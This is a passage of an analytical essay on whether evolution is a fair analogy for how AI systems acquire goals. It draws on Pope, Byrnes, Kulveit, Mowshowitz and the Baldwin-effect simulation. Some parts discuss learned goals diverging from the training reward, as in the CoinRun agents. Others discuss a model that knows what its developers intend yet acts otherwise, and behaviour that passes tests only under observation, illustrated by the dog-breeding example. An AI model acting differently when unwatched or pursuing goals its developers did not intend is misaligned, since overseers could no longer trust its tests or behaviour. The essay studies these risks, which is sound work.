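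That is a good reason to doubt that the ice cream example supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers can also choose a reward that usually, but not always, matches what they want. People don't simply pursue their rewards either. Pope accepts that most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love. Their goals therefore differ from the reward that shaped them, although in this case most of us are glad they do. Pope thinks such evidence from human learning should count for far more than evidence from evolution. He once gave them about 60% and 4% of the total weight, but later gave more weight to results from machine learning.

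He also argues that selection couldn't have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. He compares the task to steering a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the weights that store an AI's values.

If a genome corresponds to a training set-up, the experiments on bacterial genes are evidence about a search over training set-ups. In AI, engineers do most of that search. The experiments on networks are still just as relevant, because they concern the weights, which store the goals. The CoinRun agents had one training run with a correct reward, then ran past the coin on new levels. This behavior shows the gap between reward and learned goal that the evolution argument describes, and the evidence doesn't depend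 on human history.

### Evolution as the source of a learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety with the brain as a model, had made a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code for a game-playing agent, a person's lifetime of learning to the agent's training, and the adult to the trained agent. Evolution has no counterpart in this version because engineers write the code.

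Byrnes mainly asks how people will build AGI, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. A close parallel with evolution would require an automatic search to do most of the design work and produce a learner that nobody understands. Byrnes finds this unlikely, partly because it would take too long. If each new learner needed three months of learning before anyone could score it, a search that tried one at a time would get through 40 in a decade. Engineers would not wait that long without inspecting the results and making changes themselves. He adds that automatic search suits programs that are complicated but need little computation to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and need enormous amounts of computation.

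Byrnes also argues from the size of the genome. The genome holds less than a gigabyte (eight billion bits), while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has over 100 trillion connections. That is less than one bit for every 12,500 connections, so the genome can't specify most of them individually. The comparison is rough, as Byrnes acknowledges, because a perfectly regular grid of connections would store no information. It also doesn't rule out inborn goals, since a liking for sweetness may take very few bits to specify.

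Byrnes still expects serious problems with learned goals whichever way people build AGI. In a reply to CuriousApe11, he accepts evolution as an existence proof that a trained system need not aim at its reward, or even know what that reward is.

### The surface that learning creates

If selection acts on learners, a genotype's height on the fitness landscape is the organism's fitness after it has learned. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) used a deliberately extreme simulation to show how much difference learning can make.

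They imagined an organism with 20 possible connections in its brain. The circuit helps it reproduce only if all 20 are right, and getting 19 right helps no more than getting none right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible circuits, and only one is good. Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike at the good genotype, so no slope leads towards it.

One gene controls each connection and has three versions. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly and a ? leaves it to learning. In each of 1,000 tries during its life, the organism sets all its ? connections at random, and it stops if it finds the good circuit. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias* (1996), gives the fitness as

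F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000,

where i is the number of tries used. An organism with twenty 1s needs no tries and has a fitness of 20. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed, so its fitness is 1. One with k question marks and no 0s has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of success on each try, and its average fitness follows from the formula:

| Genes left to learning (all others correct) | Chance of success per try | Average fitness |
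|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | no tries needed | 20 |

Learning gives the spike in fitness sloping sides. Changing a ? to a 1 raises average fitness, because the organism has less left to learn and finishes sooner. Nothing it learns passes into its genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way.

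Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms in which half the genes were ?, a quarter 1 and a quarter 0. Only about three in a thousand had no 0s. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) reports that the 0s disappear within about 20 generations. After 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were ?, so the average organism had nine connections left to learn. By then the search had used 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible circuits.

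The question marks lasted because learning had made them almost harmless. Going from five to none adds only 0.6 to fitness. Turney describes a later 500-generation run by Harvey in which they became rarer but never vanished, because mutation kept producing new ones. In other models, learning can slow evolution. In *How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019), useful traits became genetic faster when simulated agents could learn better actions, but more slowly when they could also improve their skill by learning.

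In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) show that an organism with the good circuit in Hinton and Nowlan's model leaves, on average, slightly more than one child that has it. Hinton and Nowlan thought the average was below one because mating would break up the circuit, and they reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. A child of an organism with the circuit and a random partner has a 1/19 chance of having it too. A fitness of 20 gives the organism about 20 such children, so on average about 20/19 of them have the circuit. When Santos and colleagues ran simulations without learning, the good genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. They also say that there is no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature.

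The correction weakens the claim that evolution needed learning, but the table still shows the slope. The fitness landscape depends on how organisms learn as well as on the direct effects of their genes. The DHFR enzyme and the TetR protein don't learn, so the peaks in their landscapes may be a poor guide to genes that influence behaviour. How poor depends on what the behavioural landscape would look like without learning. If it already has gentle hills, the effect of learning on it is of little interest, as Hinton and Nowlan point out.

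Learning can also hide differences from selection. Suppose that genes set only how fast each weight changes in the door example. Learning reaches zero loss on red doors at any pair of speeds, so all these genotypes have the same fitness and the fitness landscape is flat. But the speeds determine whether the network mostly recognises redness or doors, as the earlier example with uneven variances showed, so some of these learners would treat a blue door in opposite ways. Equally good solutions can therefore differ off-distribution even if selection acts only on the learning process.

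Learning in the simulation requires the organism to recognise the good circuit when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before learning can guide evolution, and that traits now inborn may once have been goals that ancestors had to learn to reach. So even their simple learner starts with a built-in standard of success, much like the reward circuits in Pope's account.

### How much of the mind is learned?

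The case for treating the genome as training code depends on the claim that goals come mostly from learning. Byrnes names the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as members of a rival school, which holds that learning within a lifetime plays a much smaller part. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school, and that this explains some of their disagreement with him.

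If much of human motivation is inborn, selection acted on goals fairly directly, and a genome is a better match for a network's weights. Findings about peaks, neutral networks and which traits selection favors would then bear on how human goals arose. If the genome supplies only rewards, the same findings explain at most why we have those rewards. The answer may also differ between goals, since a baby's dislike of pain needs little learning and a wish to be a good doctor needs a great deal.

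How we should interpret contraception depends on whether people inherit the desire for sex or inherit only the pleasure and learn the desire. If they inherit the desire, modern people have kept an old goal and found a new way to satisfy it. If they learn it, modern people learned it in a world that already had contraceptives, and Pope's description of a new training run fits better. People behave the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the decline in births which is right.

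### Culture as a second search

Pope uses the same two-level picture to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Conservatively assuming two changes per second, he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death, and selection takes one small step per generation. If human culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In Pope's view, human abilities grew suddenly because culture began to preserve learning, so the growth required no sudden improvement in the brain. AI developers don't train a model for a billion steps, delete it and then adjust the code slightly, so he doesn't expect them to find a similar gain.

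He thinks the same thing could happen in AI only if developers built an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, gave it billions of times more optimization than the outer search gets, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from its accidents because none of them would use landmines.

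The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if human abilities had grown gradually and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, optimists would have cited that as good news about AI, so the opposite outcome must be at least somewhat bad news. He also thinks Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner learner could cause trouble even if it weren't a billion times stronger than the outer search, or if nobody built it deliberately. He adds that if modern people differ from their ancestors because they are new training runs on new data, the same will be true of each new AI system.

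Mowshowitz is right that the human outcome is some evidence about AI. How strong that evidence is depends on how well we understand what caused the outcome. If we knew that the cause was absent from AI development, the outcome would not be evidence about AI. Pope's argument relies on our knowing the cause, and Jan Kulveit argues in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that we don't.

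Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring before birth through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain that deal with actions. Kulveit asks why monkeys, with all these abilities, didn't start passing on more learning long ago if doing so was so valuable.

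Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have begun a second evolutionary search. Practices and ideas spread from brain to brain, change on the way and compete, and at some point they began to spread faster than people forgot them. This search then found fire, language and trade. The obstacle may have been that nobody had yet made a particular discovery. In Kulveit's toy example, a short magic formula makes anyone who repeats it much fitter. Our ancestors could easily have passed it on, but nobody had found it yet. Such a process could produce sudden jumps, so Kulveit thinks it favours Pope's opponents, if anything.

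A commenter replies that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge. Language may have been the missing discovery, which would make the two accounts less different than they look. A reader of Pope's essay also objects that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, although those groups had culture too.

A second search, through culture, offers another explanation of why people don't aim at genetic fitness. A celibate religious order whose members each recruit 1.1 new members over a lifetime would grow by 10% per generation, so its ideals would spread even though its members passed on no genes. If attitudes to family size spread this way, neither a map of genotypes nor a map of one brain's connections would explain them. The closest parallel in AI would be models that train on text from earlier models, where each system changes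 the landscape for the next. Pope considers this feedback risky because it could carry AI away from human values, but he thinks the risk is manageable.

Kulveit accepts evolution producing brains as a reasonable example of an outer search producing an inner one. He observes that evolution kept the brains of every other species mostly in line with fitness. This is only somewhat encouraging, because most other species have had far less power than humans to change the conditions they live in, so their goals have had fewer chances to diverge from fitness.

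### Learning inside a conversation

A language model can pick up a new rule or fact from the text in front of it without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If this corresponds to learning during life, the weights can still be paired with the genome and SGD with evolution. The parallel extends to death, since a model without external memory loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Kulveit mentions explaining something new to GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, and finding that the explanation had no effect on the next chat.

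Replying to CuriousApe11, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution might be the better comparison for future systems that learn how to learn. Byrnes likewise says the evolution analogy could work for a system whose training produces both a large store of knowledge and the ability to keep adding to it on its own. Writing in 2021, he didn't expect such a system. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could work some things out, but it could consider only a limited amount of text at once.

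He also saw a conflict between the two abilities. If training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook that it can read first, then the more biology the model already knows, the less it gains from learning to read well. The conflict is reversed in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where organisms that learn quickly gain little from having the last few connections correct at birth. Evolution largely avoided Byrnes's problem because a genome is too small to hold a textbook's worth of knowledge.

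In a comment on Pope's essay, Byrnes adds that learning in the weights can probably do things that learning from context can't, just as nobody could learn chemistry in depth from scratch in ten minutes. Another commenter replies that developers can usually train what a model works out in context back into its weights. Since then, models that reason at length before answering have made the pairing more plausible. Still, 100,000 steps of reasoning per problem is about a twelve-thousandth of the 1.2 billion changes that Pope counts in a human generation, and the model starts with far more knowledge than a newborn.

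If this pairing holds, findings about both landscapes are relevant to AI goals, but they concern what a model is disposed to learn or pursue once it starts working. Two networks with different weights but the same training loss could respond differently to a long, unfamiliar task, as the equally fit genotypes did to blue doors, and a test of short answers might not reveal the difference. Low-loss paths between trained networks would also be less reassuring, because nobody has shown that the networks along them would develop the same aims over a long task.

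### Breeding instead of natural selection

In 2026, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggested that AI training is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Breeders choose their animals' living conditions and which animals reproduce, much as AI developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. As with Simplicia's dairy farmer, the fair test is whether the animals turned out as the breeders wanted.

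By that standard, dogs are fairly encouraging. Over some ten thousand years with humans, they have developed strong oxytocin responses to human faces (oxytocin is a hormone involved in bonding). They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do come from lines that people bred for aggression.

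The critic doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might prefer ideal owners of its own design to actual humans, and replace us with them. Breeding is also imprecise, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to the data. A dog's genome is too small to encode a detailed idea of what people want from a companion, but a language model can learn one. Even so, a model can know what its developers intend and behave otherwise.

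In these respects, gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain. But a brain's basic rewards are largely fixed, and some encourage cruelty or cheating, whereas developers, like breeders, can choose what to reward. The critic therefore takes one feature from each comparison, and concludes that neither can replace studying trained models. Emergent misalignment, for example, has no obvious equivalent in people or dogs.

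In the breeding comparison, the changes in environment that Sotala stresses matter less, because a breeder can hold the target steady, but biases toward some equally good solutions over others matter as much as before. Suppose that a breeder keeps only dogs that don't bite visitors while the owner is in the room. Dogs that like strangers pass this test, but so do dogs that dislike strangers and fear their owner. If fearful dogs are easier to produce, the breeder may end up with a line of them and not find out until the owner goes out. The breeder can then start testing dogs with the owner away, but whether that repairs the line depends on whether the dogs still vary in how they feel about strangers. A developer in the same position can add examples and keep training the same network, so the findings on retraining and saved copies matter more for AI than the findings on how populations get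 stuck.
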